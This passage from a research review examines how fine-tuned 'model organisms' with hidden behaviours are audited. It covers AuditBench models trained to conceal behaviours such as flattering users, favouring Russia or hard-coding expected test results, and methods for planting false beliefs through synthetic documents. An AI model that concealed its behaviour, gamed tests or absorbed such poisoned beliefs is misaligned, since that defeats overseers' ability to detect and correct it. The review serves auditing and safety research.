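If h(fine-tuned) = (3, 1), h(base) = (1, 2) and v = (1, 0), the result is (1, 1). The first number returns to its original value and the second keeps the change from training. Resetting the direction in this way made the training documents harder to predict in all three models tested, as expected if the bias had helped predict them. It also made ordinary text easier to predict in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma it made ordinary text slightly harder to predict, but resetting unrelated directions had a similar effect.

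This is good evidence that the bias helps the model predict its training documents. But the researchers measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it still told users to bake at 450°F, so the test doesn't show that the bias causes the false beliefs.

The medical models trained by Wang and colleagues fit the overfitting account. Every training question was medical, and some of the models were trained without any unrelated data, yet at most about 1 per cent of the words decoded from those models' activation differences were related to the installed bias. One likely reason is that the loss covered only the choice of answer. A constant push towards words about medicine or dosage wouldn't have helped the model choose between the options.

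### What happens when researchers mix in other text

If narrow data cause the bias, adding broader data should reduce it. Minder and colleagues added as many as 80,000 unrelated web texts to 40,000 training documents about a false fact. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, the agent on average identified at most the rough topic in every setting they tried.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace almost entirely but noticeably weakened the false beliefs. The beliefs weakened much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Training on fewer documents reduced both the trace and the beliefs. These results leave open whether the trace contributed to the beliefs or the model learned less of everything.

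The evidence from the emergent misalignment models is clearer. When the researchers mixed ordinary chats into the bad advice used for training, the trace became weaker, but misaligned answers became only slightly less common, if at all. The subject of the advice affected the misalignment rate far more than the mixing did. At least in these models, much of the trace was probably a by-product that the behaviour didn't need.

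Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the installed behaviour. But Szablewski and colleagues later found that mixing had no consistent effect on readability at matched strength. Wang and colleagues, also writing later, advise against adding chats because doing so made the medical models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. After training on heavily formatted chats, for instance, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning samples contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model. Mixing can thus remove a trace of the installed behaviour but leave one of the added data.

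### How AuditBench compared documents with demonstrations

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into language models, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They installed each behaviour with 6,000 transcripts in some models and 40,000 documents in others. Every model then received either a milder or a stronger form of additional training that made it less likely to disclose its behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

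The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

When the agent could only chat, it succeeded in 40.2 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the milder additional training. Five white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, raised this to 46.9 per cent on average. On the corresponding demonstration-trained models, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without these tools. After the stronger additional training, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for demonstration-trained ones.

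The most successful tool dropped the chat format and had the audited model continue plain text from openings written by a second model, up to 100 at a time. It didn't use the audited model's internals. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models given the milder additional training and 82.6 per cent on those given the stronger. Its success rate across all 56 models was 58.0 per cent, which implies about 31 per cent for demonstration-trained models.

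After the milder additional training, the two routes were only six or seven points apart in ordinary chat, but with plain text the gap was more than 50 points across both kinds of additional training. Document training teaches a model to continue plain text, so the tool may simply have prompted the document-trained models to write more of their training documents.

A clue to a behaviour's topic can help an auditor find the behaviour, but it is not always enough. One document-trained model expressed scepticism of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and once the agent knew the topic, it only had to ask about AI policy. Another model hard-coded the expected test results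 into its programs instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

### Training text that resurfaces

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* gives direct evidence that document-trained models reproduce what they have read. Arcadia sampled 18,584 completions from AuditBench's document-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, without the system prompt that tells the model it is PRISM-4. Of these completions, 15.2 per cent still mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, the fictional laboratory behind it.

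In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41 per cent were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. For example, when the researchers asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the flattery model replied that the inspiration was PRISM-4's way of combining analysis with personal praise.

If the sample is representative, about 3 per cent of all completions revealed the behaviour unprompted. At that rate, an auditor who collected 100 completions would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The figure is for Qwen, whereas AuditBench's main results come from Llama, but a similar rate in Llama would explain much of why plain text worked so well.

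In a reply to the post, independent researchers reported similar leaks in many other public model organisms, including some with backdoors. Their method ranks completions by how much more probable they are under the trained model than under a reference model. The installed behaviour often appeared in the top 10 or 100 completions. Given these completions, their auditor identified AuditBench's behaviours 73 per cent of the time on average, and nearly always in the document-trained models.

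Arcadia Alignment also claimed more broadly that deliberate training damages model organisms in ways unrelated to the installed behaviour. Most of those it tested had less coherent preferences than their original models and followed instructions less well, even when their general knowledge scores hardly changed. One Qwen model from AuditBench went from using its reasoning format correctly 100 per cent of the time to 56 per cent, and sometimes began its reasoning with junk words.

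An AuditBench author replied that the team had trained the Qwen models in a new chat format without reasoning, which probably explained the broken reasoning, and that all the core results used Llama. Another commenter considered most of the remaining evidence weak, because predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, the losses in general knowledge were small, and a model trained to be poetic or funny will naturally follow precise instructions less well. The commenter accepted that the measure of coherent preferences might capture something real, and that the installed behaviours were too conspicuous for a hard test of auditing.

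The explanation of the broken reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't account for the leaks. Sheshadri and colleagues' checks suggest that the Llama models suffered only modest general damage. Three document-trained models kept an average of 95.4 per cent of the original model's performance across four tests of instruction-following, though they sometimes went off topic or made up facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4.

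Those checks followed a more serious problem, a mistake in the training data. In the first version of AuditBench, 20.3 per cent of the sampled audit transcripts contained a user message that the model had made up. Almost all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger additional training, because some of their training examples contained a user's message in place of an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers flagged for made-up user messages fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent.

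### Differences between the two training sets

AuditBench's document-trained and demonstration-trained models differed in more than the type of training data. Szablewski and colleagues point out that the AuditBench team did not explicitly match how strongly the models showed their behaviours, so some may have been easier to audit because the behaviour was stronger. The document-trained models also received more weight updates (5,000) than the demonstration-trained models (750), with one pass through the data in batches of eight.

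The documents were also all about PRISM-4 and its behaviour, whereas half of the transcripts were ordinary conversations. Document training directly trained the model to write descriptions of the behaviour, while demonstration training, which applied the loss only to the assistant's messages, mostly trained it to produce examples.

Text left out of the loss can still affect what a model writes. One of AuditBench's tools makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. With this tool, the agent discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one. The demonstration-trained model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, even though its loss had never included users' messages.

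### Topic bias, self-knowledge or a different mechanism

A topic bias could explain why white-box tools helped only with document-trained models. Those models were trained on data about a single subject with nothing else mixed in, and the tools examined activations on general questions, where a constant bias would show up. If so, the difference comes from the composition of the data, and training on demonstrations without mixing in ordinary conversations should leave a similar trace. Demonstrations did leave such a trace in the emergent misalignment models.

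Before the additional training, every document-trained model frequently disclosed its behaviour when questioned, while most demonstration-trained models did not do so reliably. A topic bias alone doesn't explain why a model can describe its own behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that training on descriptions makes a model easier to audit, presumably because the model applies what it has read about PRISM-4 to itself.

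The comparison of disclosures has a flaw, however. The Claude model that wrote the demonstration transcripts was instructed never to admit to the behaviour, so some transcripts may have directly trained models to deny it. The prompt for the documents also specified that PRISM-4 denies its behaviour, but the documents could only describe this denial. The models trained on demonstrations may therefore have disclosed less about their behaviour than they could have.

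How explicit the documents are probably matters too. Szablewski and colleagues' documents only hinted at the preference for Italian food, and the logit lens showed almost no trace of it. AuditBench's documents described each behaviour as a research finding. But AuditBench also used 40,000 documents per behaviour, compared with 224 for Italian food in the undiluted OLMo model, so the difference could be due to quantity as much as wording.

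The third possibility is that training on documents produces a different mechanism for the behaviour itself. A successful audit can't establish this, for the same reason that readability can't. A model that has memorised an article about its flattery is easier to catch, even if it flatters users through the same internal features as a model that hasn't.

Self-knowledge could also be part of the mechanism. If the model flatters users because it has stored the claim that PRISM-4 does so, then weakening that claim should reduce the flattery. If the flattery continues, the model probably stored the claim without it causing the behaviour. Whether self-knowledge plays a causal role depends partly on whether training on documents makes a model believe what they describe or only enables it to repeat the text.

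Researchers could separate the effect of describing a behaviour from the effect of the document format by swapping what the documents and chats contain. They would train one model on documents that reproduce conversations in which PRISM-4 flatters people, without commenting on the flattery. They would train another on chats in which the assistant both flatters users and describes this habit. Both models would need the same amount of training and the same share of unrelated text, and they would need to flatter users at similar rates.

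If descriptions make models easier to audit, the model trained on chats should be the easier of the two, but if the document format does, that model should be the harder one. Either result would explain the success rates, but researchers would still need a cross-test to learn whether both models flatter users by the same mechanism.

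## Does reinforcement learning change fewer circuits than supervised training?

Most comparisons of model organisms leave out reinforcement learning, but studies of mathematics, science questions and forgetting include it. Several of these studies look inside the models, and they often find that reinforcement learning preserves more of the original network than training on demonstrations does. But the demonstrations usually came from another model, and in the two cases closest to an installed disposition, supervised training also relied on circuits that already existed.

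### How researchers tell whether a circuit has changed

A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them that together carry out a task. Researchers often find circuits with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a component's output from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, for example, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to B when the user adds the hint "I think the answer is B". Replacing a head's output on the prompt with the hint with its output on the prompt without it shows whether that head carries the hint's effect.

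Researchers can repeat the test after training. If the same heads matter as much as before, training kept the circuit, and if they matter more, training strengthened it. If the behaviour has disappeared but activating the old circuit still produces it, training bypassed the circuit.

Testing every connection separately takes a run of the model for each one. Edge attribution patching estimates all of them at once. If a component's output O feeds into an activation H, removing O changes the loss by approximately

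ΔL ≈ −∇L · O

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to H. With O = (0.5, 0) and ∇L = (−0.4, 0.1), the estimate is +0.2, so the model would predict worse without this connection. The formula treats the loss as a straight line, which makes it less reliable for large outputs.

Researchers can also compare features. Two separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features differently, so a comparison needs either one autoencoder for all checkpoints or a crosscoder. A crosscoder describes several models with one list of features but gives each feature a separate vector in each model. If a feature's vector has size 4 in the trained model and 1 in the original, the trained model's share is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally.

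How much training appears to change a model can depend on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a late layer, the activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the features an autoencoder extracted from them had a similarity of only 0.56. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the autoencoder learned its features from the original model and may describe the new activations badly.

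### Features and heads after both kinds of training

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, once with demonstrations and once with rewards for correct final answers. Using crosscoders, they found that the original and trained models shared most features about equally in both cases. After supervised training, however, the trained model's share was above 0.8 for a substantial number of features, and others had almost disappeared. After reinforcement learning, few features were near either extreme. The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

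Shi and colleagues then compared the 50 most distinctive features at successive points in training. With supervised training, many of the top 50 stayed the same from early on, while with reinforcement learning the lists barely overlapped until near the end. Some of this turnover may be noise, because small fluctuations decide which features make the top 50 when none stands out much.

They also looked for features that help reinforcement learning carry over from maths to general knowledge. On questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement model got right, they found 50 such features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero lowered the reinforcement models' scores by 14 to 46 percentage points, and amplifying them raised the original models' scores by 13 to 56 points. But the choice of questions makes these figures hard to interpret. Because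 the original models started at 0% and the reinforcement models at 100%, any disturbance could only move the scores in the expected directions. The questions were also multiple choice, so even a random disturbance would have produced some correct answers.

Shi and colleagues gave both models the same questions, but the supervised model learned from a teacher's full solutions while the reinforcement model learned from its own. Supervised training also cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent, while reinforcement learning left it at 76.1. The new features could therefore represent the teacher's style or this loss of ability, and might not appear if a model learned from demonstrations in its own words.

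In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and compared the attention heads that determine each version's answers about chemistry. To find these heads, they used a search that learned, for each head in the model, whether to replace its output with its output on an altered question, such as one with a different molecule. The last row of the table gives the overlap expected if each trained model's circuit were a random selection of heads.

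| | Original model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit, out of 576 | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of the original circuit's heads still included | 100% | 52% | 68% |
| Share expected by chance | | 46% | 51% |

Each circuit contains about half of all heads, so the circuits found before and after training would overlap considerably by chance. The overlap is 17 points above chance after reinforcement learning but only 6 points above after supervised training. This suggests that reinforcement learning changes the circuit less, but an overlap so close to chance could also mean that the search finds different heads each time. Running the search twice on the same model would show how much of the change came from training.

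In the runs that learned the science task best, the original circuit kept 72.5 per cent of its heads under reinforcement learning and 59.0 per cent under supervised training. It is unclear whether the reinforcement runs started from the original model or the supervised one. According to the method description, they continued from the supervised model, but the published trajectories show both kinds of training starting from the original. If the description is right, reinforcement learning brought back heads that supervised training had displaced, rather than leaving them alone. The circuits are also for chemistry, the new task, so they don't show what happened to the circuits behind the abilities that the model forgot.

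### What reinforcement learning changes

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of maths training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from all checkpoints, which avoids the weakness of one trained only on the original model. About ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers. Those that grew stronger represented arithmetic symbols, step breaks and other formatting, while some of those that weakened represented the people, objects and units in the problem.

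When only answers in the required format counted, adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the early improvement was in formatting. With 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. A short run of reinforcement learning can therefore amount to little more than adding a steering vector, at least for a formatting habit. But Du and colleagues don't report a supervised model for comparison, and demonstrations might teach the same habit through the same features.

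A small change in features can still involve many connections. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) used edge attribution to compare four supervised models, each with about 7 billion parameters, before and after a further stage of training. On one set of maths problems, at one text length, the average strength of connections rose by 19 per cent in DeepSeek-Math and 14 per cent in Mistral after reinforcement learning. Importance also tended to spread more evenly across connections. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to engage more pathways, but on college maths problems the average strength in DeepSeek-Math fell slightly in three of four settings.

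In the pair trained with DPO, the average on the first set of problems changed by −4 to +2 per cent, depending on the length of text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO has weaker internal effects than reinforcement learning. But they had only one DPO pair and no reinforcement-learning version of the same model, so the difference could be due to the model rather than to DPO.

Earlier work had also suggested that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. In their own experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. The number format bfloat16, which developers use to save memory, can represent 1 and about 1.008 but nothing in between, so an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 is lost. With a more precise format, the models performed the same, but training no longer left weights unchanged.

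### Existing circuits that training strengthens

Jain and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning can act as a thin wrapper. Lee and colleagues reported the bypass finding the same year, after studying a model that DPO had made less toxic. Later studies compare different kinds of training and successive stages of the same training process.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* studies how language models change their answers to follow a user's hint. In three models, patching eight attention heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the changes caused by four kinds of hint, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent. The pretrained models already had this circuit and followed hints in plain text. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, made it follow hints in chats as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Patching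 the eight heads reversed 54 to 73 per cent of these changes.

Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints had a larger effect after the final reinforcement stage than before it. Swapping the two checkpoints' attention patterns in six middle layers moved the effect of hints in each checkpoint 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level. In one of the two model families, some random sets of layers worked equally well at first because they included a layer that matters for the circuit. New random sets without that layer moved the effect by less than 30 per cent. So in this case, supervised training made an existing circuit active in chats, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

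In a second case, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) examines whether a model follows a statement in the prompt that contradicts a fact it has memorised. Before further training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct followed the prompt in 55.8 per cent of the cases where it chose clearly between the two. Supervised training on such conflicts raised this to 62.0 per cent and DPO to 64.6 per cent, while five versions of GRPO reached between 56.3 and 59.5 per cent. On questions similar to the training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent.

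Gupta and Gupta disabled each of the model's 336 heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most. In every trained model they examined, seven or eight of these were also in the original model's top eight, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. None of the eight were among the most important heads for a separate memory task, so the overlap doesn't just reflect heads that matter for everything. Supervised training and DPO had changed the behaviour without changing which heads mattered most. The GRPO models kept all eight, but their behaviour had hardly changed, so there was little reason for their heads to change. Four of the five GRPO versions didn't directly reward following the prompt.

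This study also comes close to a cross-test. Gupta and Gupta found a direction for following the prompt in the original model and subtracted a multiple of it from the activations of two trained models. The share of answers that followed the prompt fell to 26.7 per cent after supervised training and 42.5 per cent after DPO, compared with 67.2 and 70.1 per cent when they used random directions. The behaviour in both models therefore depends on a direction that existed before training. But both rates were lower than the original model's 46.0 per cent under a weaker random vector, so the subtraction seems to have also suppressed prompt-following that training hadn't added. Adding the direction to the original model, at a strength without serious side effects, recovered only 35 per cent of DPO's gain.

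These results are consistent with the finding that DPO bypassed a toxic ability. Gupta and Gupta trained a model to do more of something it already did, and an existing circuit can produce that behaviour. A model can also learn to stop doing something without changing the old circuit, as long as something else prevents that circuit from affecting the answer.

### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning tends to end up close to the starting model, which Shenfeld and colleagues call RL's Razor. Many mixtures of answers can earn full reward, and reinforcement learning reaches one by reweighting answers the model already gives.

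Shenfeld and colleagues first consider a model that discards its unrewarded answers and keeps the others in their old proportions. They show that this mixture has the smallest KL divergence from the current model of any that always earns the reward. In the earlier dinner example, it is two-thirds risotto and one-third lasagne, with a divergence of 1.20, compared with 2.30 for lasagne alone. They then prove that, under idealised conditions, repeated updates lead to the closest fully rewarded mixture. Small gradient steps don't reach it exactly because they increase the likelier dish's share relative to the other, but even risotto alone would have a divergence of only 1.61.

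"RL's Razor" tested whether a model forgets more when its answers on a new task move further from those of the starting model. It used a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes, then trained it further on a task where any even digit was a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. Divergence from the starting model on this task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. In language models, divergence on the new task accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the small network's activations accounted for only 52 to 55 per cent, so the result concerns the model's answers and doesn't establish that its circuits stay the same.

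Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that outputs diverged more after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even though more of the original heads remained. They measured this divergence on older tasks, whereas RL's Razor concerns the new task, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. The result does show that a model can stay closer to the original in its circuits without staying closer in its outputs.

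### On-policy data or the reward?

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, possibly because it trains on the model's own current answers (on-policy training) or because it lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations separately by comparing four training methods on science questions. Two methods were on-policy and two used answers from other sources, and one method in each pair also lowered the probability of wrong answers. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting, while lowering the probability of wrong answers made little difference.

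In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether selecting answers by reward is enough to prevent forgetting. They used ordinary supervised training to train Llama and Qwen models on the models' own correct answers. When all the answers were generated before training began, the models still forgot a lot. Qwen models that generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data forgot little or nothing. The same reward selected the answers in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most cases.

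On-policy data isn't strictly necessary to limit forgetting either. In the digit experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a reinforcement-trained model matched reinforcement learning's balance between learning and forgetting. These results suggest that forgetting depends mainly on which answers the training favours, and that sampling from the current model is a convenient way to find answers close to its own.

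Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from the training settings. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, lowering the learning rate and batch size for supervised training reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on older abilities. They also revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general-knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues' supervised model had lost 38.5 points on other tasks, while GRPO lost nothing. With different settings, supervised training matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

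Poor tuning may not explain the whole difference. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results of each method. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate when training on the model's own answers reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task. Circuit comparisons still need to control for the learning rate.

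The source of the demonstrations also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible explanation by showing, in a simplified mathematical model, that learning a demonstrator's style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers even if every demonstration is correct.

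### From maths to installed dispositions

Most of these experiments reward correct answers to questions that the model can already sometimes solve. A preference for Italian food has no correct answer, and its circuit may come from demonstrations that developers used before reinforcement learning. Giving in to hints and trusting the prompt over memory are closer to installed dispositions, and in both cases training mostly strengthened existing circuits. The same is therefore plausible for flattery, which models already show, but these two cases are weaker evidence about a fixation on submarines or a false belief about butter.

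Researchers could separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the text's source by training the same disposition into three copies of a model. The first would learn from another model's chats, the second from supervised training on its own rewarded answers, with new answers generated throughout training, and the third from reinforcement learning. If the second copy's circuit resembled the third's more than the first's, the source of the text would explain much of the difference that studies now attribute to reinforcement learning.

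What reinforcement learning strengthens may also depend on the starting model. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of maths data, then rewarded correct answers. One model initially wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in one code format and 28 per cent in another, but soon used the second almost exclusively. A new model pretrained on twice as much data in the first format started with similar proportions but ended up using the first format, even though that format was less accurate at the start. The study did not examine circuits, but its results suggest that the same reward could strengthen different computations in two models that behaved similarly before reinforcement learning.

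## Do synthetic documents make a model believe what they say?

AuditBench's document-trained models could describe their own behaviours, but a model can repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else. Researchers have studied this difference by training models on documents that assert false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The trained model mostly treats a plausible claim like the rest of its knowledge. It often repeats a claim that contradicts basic knowledge too, but stops asserting it when challenged. Even a claim that passes the usual tests of belief may not affect later learning as expected.

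### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a chosen claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and then revises them. For their main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They began every synthetic document with the same short tag and excluded the tag from the training loss. Llama could then learn to associate the claim's subject, such as cakes, with the tag, and it brought up that subject less often in unrelated conversations.

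More varied documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but they made it much more likely to use the claim in indirect reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, varied the documents by combining 18 document types, six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the claim, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. They aimed to produce 500 documents per claim from the 1,296 possible combinations.

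In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, documents that stated the claim consistently also installed it better than documents that were vague about it or contradicted it. Realism mattered much less, and citing famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference.

The document format may not be essential. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on chats in which the assistant stated the false claim. When they computed the loss only on the assistant's words, as is usual for demonstrations, the chats instilled the claim less strongly than documents did. When they included the user's words in the loss, chats worked as well as documents. Part of the difference between training on documents and training on demonstrations may therefore come from which tokens the loss covers.

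### Three measures of belief

In this research, a model counts as believing a claim if it treats the claim the way it treats what it learned in its original training. Slocum and colleagues look for three signs of this.

- **Use in distant reasoning.** The model gets tasks that depend on the claim but don't mention it. For the cake claim, it might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
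- **Persistence under challenge.** A system prompt tells the model that it has just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or a second model argues against the claim over four turns.
- **Internal resemblance to true statements.** A probe learns to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then reads a false statement from the documents and its true counterpart. The result counts as belief only if the probe gets both wrong, labelling the false statement true and the true one false.

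They compared synthetic documents with two other ways of installing a claim. One was a system prompt asserting the claim, the most effective of 20 written by Claude. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for the best baking temperature.

### Plausible claims hold and absurd ones give way

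Prompts and documents both led the model to use most of the 24 false claims when reasoning about distantly related questions. AlphaEdit often changed one detail but left the model without a coherent account of the rest. When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models usually defended it by citing details from the documents. The claims they did not defend were mostly ones that contradict basic knowledge. The last column of the table shows the results of a stricter probe.

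| Kind of claim | Example | Document-trained model under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually kept the claim | Missed every false claim |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually kept the claim | Missed three of five |
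| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually kept the claim | Detected the false claims |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave it up | Detected the false claims |

Such a belief can be inconsistent. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as the error.

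Longer reasoning didn't help models recover the truth. Slocum and colleagues installed six claims in Qwen3-32B, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to be critical. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. It usually moved towards the truth on obvious falsehoods but away from it on more plausible claims.

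The ordinary truth probe classified most claims as true whether they came from documents or from a prompt. Prompted models readily abandoned the claims when challenged, so a positive result from this probe can't be enough to establish belief. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues installed 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects for which they had installed no claims. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the installed claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting what the model had learned from synthetic documents.

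The model may still believe a claim that this probe detects, because the probe may have picked up the style of the false documents. It relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how ordinary a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. It accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. Documents seem to strengthen a possibility that the model already gives some weight, and they are less effective when it gives almost none.

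### Could the model be pretending?

A model told to pretend that a claim is true can look as if it believes the claim. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* reports that a model given this instruction scored 100 per cent on all four belief measures from an earlier study of document training. Two of these measures used multiple-choice questions and two used free-form answers.

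Slocum and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the model to pretend the claims were true. The prompted model upheld the claims when asked about them directly but often dropped them when told to scrutinise its reasoning, while models trained on documents mostly kept them. In the forum post, however, models told to pretend kept doing so almost perfectly under similar challenges. The two studies used different claims and prompts, so a challenge that exposes pretending in one setting may miss it in another.

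Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that contained a false claim, under a system prompt that said the claim was false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim, whereas a model trained on synthetic documents asserts it without any instruction.

Merely labelling the documents as false did not have this effect. In one version, every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another, the warning also listed the false details. Both warnings weakened belief in obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible claims, even though the model could recognise the warning when asked about it. The warnings may have had so little effect on plausible claims because the model was still trained to predict the hundreds of tokens that followed, which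 treated the claim as true.

The forum post suggested testing beliefs that would be harmful to act on, because a model trained to avoid harm might refuse to act on a claim it was only pretending to believe. Its example was the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. Llama 3.3 70B, trained on 10,000 documents about bleach, rarely recommended it to users who planned to drink it, but the pretending prompt reached only 20 per cent on the same test. A reply pointed out that the model had barely learned the claim, perhaps because its documents were inconsistent. The test is promising, but this experiment provides little evidence about whether documents produce belief.

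### When demonstrations change what a model says

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used demonstrations instead of documents to fine-tune models to speak as historical figures. They then tested the models on claims that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false. A model playing Darwin asserted that light travels through an invisible aether, then largely withdrew the claim when the user said that many experts disagreed. A truth probe's output had hardly changed, so the training had changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true.

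Emergent misalignment gave the opposite result. Models trained on bad advice defended false claims about historical atrocities roughly half the time, and the truth probe's scores for those claims moved substantially towards "true". The models defended ordinary true statements less often, so they hadn't simply become more likely to defend any statement.

Both groups learned from demonstrations, with a comparable recipe and amount of training, so the training route doesn't determine whether a model's representation of truth changes. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds, but the models' behaviour when challenged supports the same conclusion.

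To look for signs of disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They then used the Jacobian lens to measure how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. These words were rare when a model discussed the claim it had learned and more common when it discussed false claims it hadn't learned. This makes it less likely that the models were repeating claims they internally represented as false.

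But a low reading doesn't guarantee a firm belief. Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on documents about many claims, with each document's claim placed before it in the system prompt, so that the model would accept any new claim put there. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on new ones without citing the prompt in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. The lens showed as little sign of disbelief as in the models trained on a single claim, but this kind of model gave up its claims more readily when a user pushed back.

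### Beliefs tied to a character

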